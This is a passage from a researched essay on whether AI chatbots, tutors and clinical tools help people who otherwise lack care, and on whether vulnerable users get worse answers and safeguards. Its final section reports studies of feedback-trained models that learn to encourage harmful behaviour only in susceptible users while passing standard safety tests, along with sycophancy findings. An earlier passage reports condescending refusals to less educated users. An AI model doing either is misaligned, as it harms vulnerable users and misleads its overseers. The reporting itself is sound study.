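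The same reasoning applies to a company that could spend the same money on giving poor patients a chatbot worth 3 points or one worth 8. The company may have had no duty to enter the market, but once it is willing to spend the money, it should provide the better chatbot. It can't answer its critics by asking whether they would rather it gave the patients nothing, because they can consistently say that the worse chatbot is better than nothing and that providing it is still wrong.

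The comparison with Horton's case is limited because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, while better AI usually costs more. It may need a more expensive model, for example, or staff to step in during emergencies. Suppose a charity could serve 1,000 people with the cheaper version or 300 with the better one. With the values above, the cheaper version would produce 3,000 points and the better one 2,400, so choosing the cheaper one might be reasonable. The problem is most serious when the improvement costs almost nothing, such as turning on a safeguard that the developer has already built for its paying customers.

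### The HIV trials of the 1990s

Doctors had a similar dispute about whether it is enough to improve on local conditions. In 1994, an American and French trial found that a long course of the drug zidovudine cut the share of HIV-positive mothers who passed the virus to their babies from about 25% to 8%. Few poor countries could afford it. Researchers therefore tested shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, and in most of these trials they gave the comparison group a placebo.

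In *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission of the Human Immunodeficiency Virus in Developing Countries* (1997), Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe attacked the use of placebo groups in such trials. In 15 of the 16 trials they counted in developing countries, some or all of the women didn't receive antiretroviral drugs. They argued that the researchers should have compared the short course of drugs with the long one that was known to work. Defenders of the trials said that women in the placebo groups got the local standard of care, which was nothing. Lurie and Wolfe replied that this standard existed because governments couldn't pay what drug companies charged, not because of any medical judgement.

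Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the two American government health agencies that supported many of the trials, defended them in *Ethical Complexities of Conducting Research in Developing Countries* (1997). They pointed out that in Malawi, the long course for one mother and her baby cost more than 600 times the country's yearly health spending per person. Officials there needed to know whether a course they might be able to afford was safe and did any good under local conditions. A placebo trial would show this clearly. If researchers compared the two courses and the short one did worse, officials might still not know whether it was better than nothing. In 1998, a placebo-controlled trial in Thailand found that a short course roughly halved transmission, which gave poorer countries a treatment they were more likely to be able to afford.

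The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, changed several times during and after this dispute. The 2000 version required researchers to test new treatments against the best current ones, and allowed placebos where no proven treatment existed. A note added in 2002 also allowed placebos for compelling scientific reasons. The 2013 version keeps that exception, but only if going without the best proven treatment doesn't put patients at additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. None of these versions lists a treatment's local price as a reason to withhold it.

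The comparison with AI isn't exact, because the placebo groups went without a drug so that researchers could learn something, whereas people given a chatbot get more than they had. Trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list are a closer parallel. Such a trial can answer Varmus and Satcher's question, whether the affordable option works at all, and a country with almost no therapists needs to know that. But Lurie and Wolfe's objection still applies if a government uses the trial to show that the chatbot is good enough, because the government is then treating its own failure to employ therapists as the standard that the chatbot has to meet.

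### People for the rich and machines for the poor

Pugh thinks the shortage of human carers and teachers is a political choice, and fears it will lead to a two-tier system in which well-off people keep their human doctors, therapists and teachers while poor people get software. In *Alone Together* (2011), the sociologist Sherry Turkle describes people telling her that robots could look after the old because there was nobody to do the job. She objected that they were treating the shortage as a fact of nature. She also noticed that people who began by calling a machine better than nothing could end up calling it simply better. The changes in preference that Shi and colleagues measured show how this could happen even in someone who started out wanting a human.

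The two tiers appear in people's reasons for using AI, though not yet in who uses it. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, income made no clear difference to the use of AI for mental health. But poor users are 16 times as likely as rich ones to say they asked a chatbot because they couldn't pay for a doctor. If the answer is bad, a rich user can still see a doctor.

People need help now. A German patient who faces a 142-day wait for therapy gains nothing in that time from the principle that she deserves a therapist. If officials withhold a useful chatbot to avoid a two-tier system, the rich will still have their therapists, and she will have neither a therapist nor a chatbot. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* makes a similar point about lonely or very shy people, for whom the benefits of an AI companion might substantially outweigh the concerns. The delay could seriously harm some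 of those waiting, and it seems wrong to make them go without help in order to put pressure on a government.

The argument that AI is better than nothing is convincing against a ban, but weaker as a defence of whoever caused the shortage. Pugh and Turkle worry mainly that chatbots will later make the waiting list look less urgent, and that the money for therapists will go elsewhere. Helping one patient with a chatbot this year may mean that another, who would have seen a therapist in five years' time, never does. That second patient is easy to overlook because nobody can identify her.

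Another objection doesn't depend on displacement. Stamatis and colleagues cite early research suggesting that people who face financial or other barriers to care may see AI tools as relegation to an inferior kind of care. They consider this understandable, given how often health systems have offered poor people inadequate solutions. It can be insulting to be told that a machine is good enough for you by someone who would never accept it for their own family. That insult is a real harm, but it is more a reason for officials to change how they offer the service than to withhold it. A chatbot gives a patient an extra option if she can turn it down without losing her place in the queue. She has no real choice if accepting it takes her off the waiting list or refusing it leaves her with nothing.

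Much therefore depends on whether human services survive alongside the AI, and officials could check this fairly easily. A clinic that offers a chatbot to everyone on its waiting list can record how many patients reach a therapist, how long they wait and how many therapists it employs, then compare these figures with those from before it introduced the chatbot.

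## Whether AI has in fact done better than no service

The argument for giving AI to people who would otherwise get nothing depends on the AI helping them. Researchers have tested whether it does in randomised trials of chatbots, tutors and clinical software, though in many of those trials the comparison group received some other form of help.

A trial's comparison group determines what the trial can show. In a waiting-list trial, some participants get the AI straight away and the rest get it later. This nearly tests whether AI is better than nothing. But those who get the AI also get a routine and a reason to expect improvement, and those who know they are waiting may put off looking for other help. If the comparison group reads a self-help book or keeps a diary, the trial shows whether AI adds anything beyond a cheap activity. Only a trial that includes human carers, teachers or clinicians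 can show what people gain or lose when AI replaces them.

### Chatbots compared with a waiting list

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College built on a generative language model. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the 210 American participants had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, Therabot prompted 106 of them daily to chat with it, while the other 104 waited for access. The first group could then keep using it without prompts for another four weeks.

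After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting-list group, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. So about 3.5 points of the improvement were due to the chatbot, and the remaining 43% would probably have happened without it. Clinicians usually count a fall of five points as meaningful for an individual patient. The benefits for anxiety and for worries about weight were large, at 0.84 and 0.82 standard deviations.

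Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms after eight weeks, but by then the waiting-list group had also improved, by a little over half as many points. Jacobson called the results comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. No group in the trial was treated by therapists, so he was comparing it with other trials, whose patients may have been different. Almost three quarters of Therabot's users weren't in treatment, but about 60% of the participants had a degree, and all had volunteered to try a chatbot.

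Staff also supervised Therabot, reading its messages after it had sent them. They contacted participants 15 times about safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made about one correction for every 2,100 messages, or one for every eight users. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 12,000 corrections. Heinz said that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The trial is good evidence that a supervised chatbot is better than a waiting list, but it didn't test an unsupervised one.

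*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. For three weeks, 44 adults used a therapy app called ChatMind, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 got nothing. If someone mentioned self-harm, ChatMind automatically directed them to a helpline. For the ChatGPT group, the researchers relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards.

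Depression scores on the same questionnaire fell by 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind, and 0.44 more with ChatGPT, than in the group that got nothing. On a second depression questionnaire, the differences were 0.25 and 0.12. Neither was statistically significant, nor were the differences in anxiety and wellbeing. Only 17 of the 44 ChatMind users finished all nine sessions. Kuta and colleagues recruited partly through a wellbeing app from ChatMind's parent company and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are seriously ill.

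A trial in China found no clear benefit. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 90 anxious adults aged 18 to 30 to a chatbot, a student counsellor or no treatment for four weeks. The research team monitored every chatbot conversation. Anxiety fell significantly in both treated groups, but neither did significantly better than the untreated group. With only 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The chatbot also ran on GPT-3.5, a model that was already old at the time.

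Pooling trials gives a steadier estimate than a single trial, but the trials pooled so far mostly tested older technology. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants, lasting one to 16 weeks. The chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.40 standard deviations, but their average effect on anxiety, a reduction of 0.03, was indistinguishable from zero. Eight of the ten chatbots chose from prewritten replies instead of generating them. The largest trial, with 487 adults in Malawi, compared the chatbot with a waiting list. It was the only trial in a low-income country, where people without a chatbot are more likely to have no care at all.

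*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, reports on a larger meta-analysis of 18 trials and 3,477 people, giving average benefits of 0.26 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. The meta-analysis described the effect on depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy, but its comparison groups had mostly been on waiting lists or read books, and none is listed as having had face-to-face therapy.

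Chatbots therefore probably reduce mild or moderate depression a little over a few weeks, compared with doing nothing. The evidence on anxiety is weaker, because the large benefit in the Therabot trial hasn't appeared in most other trials.

### Compared with a book, a diary or a toy

Some of a chatbot's benefit could come from regularly doing something about one's problems. In the first trial of a mental health chatbot, Woebot, the comparison group was therefore given an e-book about depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that after two weeks, the American college students who had used Woebot were less depressed than the comparison group by about 0.44 standard deviations, with no significant difference in anxiety. So talking to even a simple chatbot seems to help more than being given something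 to read. But a special therapy app may not help much more than an ordinary chatbot, since ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT in the trial by Kuta and colleagues.

AI has had less success in reducing loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester university students either chatted every day with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, texted an unfamiliar student, or wrote one sentence in a diary. Students who chatted with Sam felt less negative afterwards than those who kept the diary, but they scored no better on a standard loneliness questionnaire at the end of the trial.

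This seems to contradict the experiments reviewed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, where talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. Timing may explain the difference. Those experiments measured how lonely people felt around the time of a conversation, and over a week of daily use the relief returned each day but didn't build up. A companion could therefore relieve someone's loneliness for a while each day without making them less lonely in general.

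Better evenings might be worth a lot to a widow who spends days without seeing anybody. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, suggested that AI companions could be valuable to isolated people such as the elderly, who have fewer other chances to socialise than students do. That is a reasonable guess, but a trial of students can't test it.

The best trial with older people tested a much simpler machine, a robotic baby seal called Paro. Moyle and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents had three short sessions a week with Paro for ten weeks, others had the same seal with its robotics switched off, and the rest had their usual care. On video recordings, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with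 usual care. But the working seal did better than the switched-off one only at getting residents to look at it and talk to it. Without the switched-off seal as a comparison, people would have attributed benefits to the robotics that a soft toy could provide.

### Compared with a human

Texting with a random first-year student who had no training reduced loneliness more than texting with the chatbot Sam. Sam expressed more empathy than the students did, but people were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the difference in loneliness may be because a chatbot's user receives support but never gets to give any. Students with a human partner were the most likely to keep texting after the study ended.

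In the Chinese trial, the counsellors were undergraduates with three months of training, and Huang and colleagues told the participants who had a counsellor that they were talking to an AI. These participants still felt they had been helped more than the chatbot group did. Prejudice against machines can't explain the difference, because both groups thought they were talking to one. In interviews, participants described the human help as more flexible and personal.

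Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, also misled some participants about whether their feedback came from a human or an AI. The study had 263 participants with social anxiety, and all but 43, who were on a waiting list, took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Of those who took the course, 88 got weekly feedback from human therapists, 88 got it from an AI, and 44 got none. Half of each feedback group believed the wrong source was writing to them.

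People who took the course improved by 1.23 standard deviations more than those on the waiting list. That figure includes people who got no feedback, so most of it can't be credited to the AI. The difference between AI and human feedback was about 0.10 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Before the course, participants expected human feedback to be more credible, but their beliefs about the source of their feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms.

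The trial by Hlynsson and colleagues did not show that the AI was as good as the therapists. They had decided in advance that a gap of up to 3.3 points on a 68-point scale would be small enough to ignore, but their results were compatible with a gap of as much as 5.9 points, partly because the trial stopped early with 263 of the planned 480 people. A licensed psychologist also read every AI message before it was sent and changed none. That is encouraging, but the service still included human support.

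### Tutors with a teacher in the room

In schools, too, the most cited success for AI had humans present. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils, typically aged 15, worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on GPT-4. They could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. The researchers picked participants at random from volunteers and compared them with those not picked.

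At the end, participants scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 higher on its English section. They also scored 0.21 higher on their regular English exam, which covered the whole year, so they hadn't just learned to pass the researchers' test.

A gain of 0.23 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. De Simone and colleagues also equate the programme's gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. Both descriptions can be right only if pupils normally learn very little in a year, so the second depends as much on how slowly pupils learn at school as on how much the chatbot helped. Pupils who were already doing well gained most, as did those from better-off families.

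Teachers had three days of training for the programme. They opened each session with a suggested prompt, walked around to keep pupils on task and warned them about the chatbot's mistakes, but they didn't teach the material. In the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, three members of the team say they can't separate the chatbot's effect from those of the teachers, the prompts and the other pupils. They believe the chatbot played a central role, because other after-school programmes in the region have usually achieved less. Even if they are right, a village without a teacher couldn't run the programme they tested.

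In a study in Ghana, which De Simone and colleagues summarise, AI came closer to replacing a teacher. Pupils had a phone for one hour a week and studied maths on their own with an AI tutor through a messaging app. They improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than pupils without access.

AI can also be worse than nothing for learning. In a Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, high school pupils practised maths over four sessions. Those given an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without chatbots. They seem to have relied on it instead of learning to solve the problems themselves. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A pupil with a phone and no teacher is likely to have the ordinary version, and nobody to notice if she copies its answers.

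None of these trials compared an AI tutor with a human one. Kestin and colleagues compared AI with good teaching at Harvard and found that undergraduates learned more physics studying at home with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class, where students solve problems together with an instructor's help. The instructors had designed the tutor carefully for those lessons, and Harvard students are unusually good at studying alone. But the result shows that AI can sometimes outperform not just the absence of teaching but a skilled human teacher.

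### A second opinion in Nairobi

The largest medical studies have tested AI as support for clinicians. At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult system reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means the clinician must look at the advice before continuing, though they don't have to follow it.

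*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI support system. Several of the researchers work for Penda Health, the clinic operator, or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the system.

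The study also shows roughly how good the available care was. The system prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, or about 5.5 per 100. If that was a 16% reduction, clinicians without the system made such errors in about 5.5 ÷ 0.16 = 34% of visits. The same calculation gives a treatment error rate of about 55%. The reviewers could only judge what the clinicians had written down, so some of these may have been gaps in the notes rather than errors in care. Even so, a patient who compares AI with "a doctor" in the abstract is imagining much better care than these clinicians gave.

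Fewer recorded errors didn't clearly make patients healthier. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the system said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference wasn't significant. A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI-assisted officers and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but this wasn't statistically significant either. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 overall, which left little room for improvement.

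One reason for the disappointing result may be that clinicians often ignored the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified 72% of the time. iAfrica reports that two patients died during the earlier study, and that reviewers thought both deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had followed the alerts.

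The AI was working from a history and an examination that a clinical officer had recorded. Without the officer, it would have had only what the patient thought to mention, so we can't conclude that the patients would have been better off with the AI alone.

### When AI does better than the doctor available

Microsoft has tested AI that gathers the information itself, though in a simulation. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. For more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports 80% for the system and 47% for doctors.

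An earlier version had scored 85.5% on 304 of the journal's cases, against 20% for 21 doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those doctors couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. The new study partly answers this objection, because its doctors could look things up and the AI still did more than twice as well. But specialists would normally handle cases this hard, and the study didn't include them, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study didn't measure what happened to real patients, although Microsoft plans a hospital study.

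The absence of specialists matters less than it may seem for the question of who should get AI. Plenty of people can see a generalist but not a specialist, and for them the generalist is the right comparison. The human in the other trials was rarely an ideal one either:

| Human in the comparison | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| A random first-year student | Reducing loneliness | The human |
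| Undergraduate counsellors | Treating anxiety | Neither beat no treatment, but participants felt the humans helped more |
| 13 therapists, ten of them students | Giving feedback in an online therapy course | No significant difference |
| Instructors in a Harvard physics class | Teaching physics | The AI |
| Generalist doctors with reference materials | Diagnosing very hard cases | The AI |

In the five comparisons, AI did best at tasks with a correct answer and worst at keeping people company, though five are too few to establish a firm rule. The baseline can therefore differ between two needs of the same person. For example, an old man in a remote town might get a better diagnosis from AI than from his doctor, but better company from almost any neighbour than from AI.

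Once AI outperforms the available human at a task, "better than nothing" is no longer the main argument for it. People who already have a doctor have a reason to want it too, and a health service that insists on human diagnosis for the sake of equality could be giving poor patients less accurate diagnoses. If AI takes over diagnosis from a less accurate generalist, patients may still lose the other things the generalist did for them, such as examining them or noticing that they had stopped taking their pills.

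But good performance in a simulation may not carry over to someone who has only a phone. In the simulation, MAI-DxO got a result for every test it asked for. If the case file didn't include a test, a model made up a realistic result. Ordinary people may also struggle to describe what is wrong. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do. On their own, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. The chatbot users often left out important details or didn't take in the answer. The chatbots dated from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for the information they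 need, but a health ministry still can't tell from a high score for the AI alone how much it will help patients.

### What short trials miss

Even a well-run trial can miss serious harm if the harm is rare. If a chatbot caused a dangerous crisis in one user in 1,000, a service with a million users would harm about a thousand people. Yet the chance that none of Therabot's 106 users would be affected is about 90% (0.999 to the power of 106). The four trials of Therabot, of ChatMind and ChatGPT, of the Chinese chatbot and of the Swedish feedback system had 328 AI users in total, and the chance of seeing no case among them would still be 72%. A trial would need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

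The trials also left out many of the people most likely to come to harm. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded people with a significant risk of suicide or severe depression. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. These were sensible precautions, but a clinic that offers a chatbot to everyone on its waiting list can't assume the results apply to the patients at highest risk. People who can't get other help may be in worse condition than the trial volunteers, and they won't have researchers to step in when something goes wrong.

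Most of these trials lasted between two and nine weeks, too short to show whether people come to depend on an AI. The evidence for longer periods is mostly observational. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,451 people who had written on Reddit about their own Replika, a popular AI companion. It compared their posts from the year before they joined a Replika forum with those from the year after, and with the posts of similar people who didn't use a companion. After joining, Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but their language also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

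This is a warning sign but not proof of harm. Somebody may turn to Replika because a marriage is ending, and would have become lonelier with or without it. The study period also included Replika's removal of erotic role-play in early 2023, which upset many users. People may also write more openly about loneliness once they find a forum where others do. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers on the student loneliness trial, told 404 Media that chatbots could be like "social junk food", which feels good at the time but doesn't nourish people as human relationships do. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a companion or go without one, and follow them for a year or more.

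Displacement is even harder to detect, because most trials randomise individual patients. If a clinic gives a chatbot to half the people on its waiting list and later decides to hire fewer therapists, both halves will wait longer, so comparing them will not reveal the loss. To detect it, researchers would have to randomise whole clinics or districts and follow them for several years.

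## Whether vulnerable users get weaker models and weaker safeguards

A service that does better than nothing on average can still treat some people worse than others. Vulnerable users are less able than most to notice, refuse or recover from bad treatment by a system, because of age, illness, isolation, poverty or language. They could get worse behaviour from the model, less required testing before release, or weaker legal protection afterwards. Any of these can happen without the others. A model might answer Hausa speakers as accurately as English speakers even though nobody had checked, and a state with strict laws can still have bad chatbots.

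### Worse answers to the same question

Some language models have given less accurate answers to people who seemed less educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They compared the models' answers with and without a short biography of the person asking. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers, and accuracy dropped most for users who were both. On the science questions, only Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users.

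Claude also refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The other two models didn't refuse these users more often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. In one, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it gave other users the correct answer.

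The biographies were partly caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But many chatbots now store what users tell them, so details such as someone's schooling may carry over into later conversations. Later models seem to vary less. *Who's Asking?* (2025) compared three Claude models and found lower accuracy for people presented as having a basic reading level, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers varied much less from person to person than those of the older Claude 3 Sonnet. All these models are now well out of date.

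Even without a biography, people reveal something about themselves through how fluently they write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate requests for writing help that people had typed in Chinese into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and another model scored the answers out of five. Each step up a four-level scale for one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or organisation, raised the score by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points, and someone whose English is weak in several ways would lose more.

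Requests with poor vocabulary or organisation tended to get answers with the same faults, although the models didn't copy spelling mistakes. A woman who wants help with a letter to her landlord because her English is poor may therefore get a weaker letter than a fluent neighbour would. This could happen without any prejudice, because a confused request gives the model less information. A human adviser could ask her what she meant, but Zhou and colleagues tested only the models' first replies, so they didn't measure whether clarification would improve the answers.

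In *DischargeSim* (2025), models explained hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. Here too, patients without a high school education got poorer explanations than better educated ones. Pugh's engineers had built their virtual nurse to do the same job for low-income patients.

### Less-used languages

How much accuracy people lose by writing in a less-used language depends heavily on which model they use. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, using translations checked by doctors and other medical experts. The five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six more widely used languages. The gap for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, was 26.8 points. Three models adapted for medicine still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points. Most of the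 loss was in Swahili and Zulu, while the models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese or Chinese.

In a small Nigerian study, *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models on 12 questions they wrote about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, each in both English and Hausa. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether he can stop his treatment, which normally takes six months. Five of the models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer without the internet, and the sixth was a leading model that needs a connection. Two Hausa speakers independently scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or missing one and −1 for a harmful one.

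| Models | Average score in English | Average score in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small local models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One leading model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Giving no answer scores zero on this scale, so in Hausa the local models were on average no better than not replying. The other rater scored them slightly higher, at 0.18. Some models produced nothing usable, and one often replied in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Others gave fluent but wrong advice, which is more dangerous because a patient might follow it. In Hausa, 25% or 38% of the local models' answers were harmful, compared with 5% in English. The Hausa figure depends on how Gabriel and colleagues counted useless replies to emergencies.

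With so few questions, the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap between the leading model and the local ones is large. This suggests that the problem is less the Hausa language than the models people can run where the internet is unreliable. Even if some AI now gives good medical advice in Hausa, a village clinic could still have a model that doesn't. Where the internet is good, people with less money may still get weaker models, because companies often keep their most capable ones for paying customers.

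Safeguards against harmful answers have also been weaker in less-used languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which prompts in these languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in widely used ones, even when the user wasn't trying to get it. In a newer test of a small Llama model, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports unsafe replies to none of 75 harmful requests in English but to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Errors in translation or in the software that labelled the replies could account for some of the 35.

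Models' safeguards aren't always weaker in languages other than English. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, found that models tended to give less harmful help in Korean than in English when people asked about things like weapons and terrorism. This result may not apply to a frightened patient writing in Yoruba, because Korean is much better represented online and a patient's questions are different from requests about weapons.

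### The same answer, more danger

A model can also put some users in more danger than others by giving everyone the same answer. Advice to eat less and exercise harder may suit most people who want to lose weight, but it could kill someone with anorexia who hasn't mentioned the illness.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether AI advice is less safe for vulnerable users. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money without any information about the person asking. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both with and without a description of the client. Without one, it typically rated the answers 5, or "safe". When the description was of a highly vulnerable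 client, its typical rating for the same answers dropped to 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For clients with low vulnerability, the rating stayed the same or rose.

Kempermann and colleagues didn't compare o3's ratings with those of human experts. o3 may rate any advice more cautiously when given details of a client's debts and illnesses, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a drop is plausible, and if it is real, safety tests designed around an average user will miss some of the danger to vulnerable users.

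Users could partly reduce the danger by saying more about themselves. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about a highly vulnerable client to the question, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still a point below what the judge gave without knowing the client. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found larger benefits in eight models that can interpret images, including GPT-5, all of which gave safer answers when they had background information. Without it, they often gave stock advice, such as to consult a professional, which is little help to someone who can't get one.

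These results seem to conflict with those of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, whose models did worse when given more information about the user. The kind of question may explain the difference. The right answer to a science question is the same for everyone, so a biography can only add irrelevant detail or bias the answer. Good advice about debt, however, depends on how much someone earns and owes. A model should therefore use information about a user to choose which dangers to mention and how to explain them, but it should give every user a true answer.

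### Training on what users like

Developers could also unintentionally make a model more dangerous to vulnerable users by training it to please people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest rewarded sensible advice.

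Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage only them. An invented example shows why training would produce this. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, two of whom want encouragement, and it gains a point for each thumbs-up and loses one for each thumbs-down:

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 98 | 2 | 96 |
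| Encourages everyone | 2 | 98 | −96 |
| Encourages only the two who want it | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The gain from targeting the susceptible users is small, but training reinforces whatever scores highest. In the experiment, their biographies contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held without those hints, as long as something else distinguished them from the other users.

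Ordinary safety tests would probably miss this behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding conventional safety training improved the test scores but didn't help much with the therapy chatbot, so a developer who relied on those scores could believe the problem had gone away.

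The experiment is limited because its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues don't claim that they were typical of real ones. Later evidence makes some of the findings more believable. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had added a reward based on users' ratings to an update of GPT-4o, and that this may have helped make the model sycophantic. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings that real users gave Claude. Conversations that could have weakened users' control over their own beliefs or decisions got a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. This evidence shows that users sometimes reward replies that may be bad for them, but not that a company's model has learned to pick out susceptible people.

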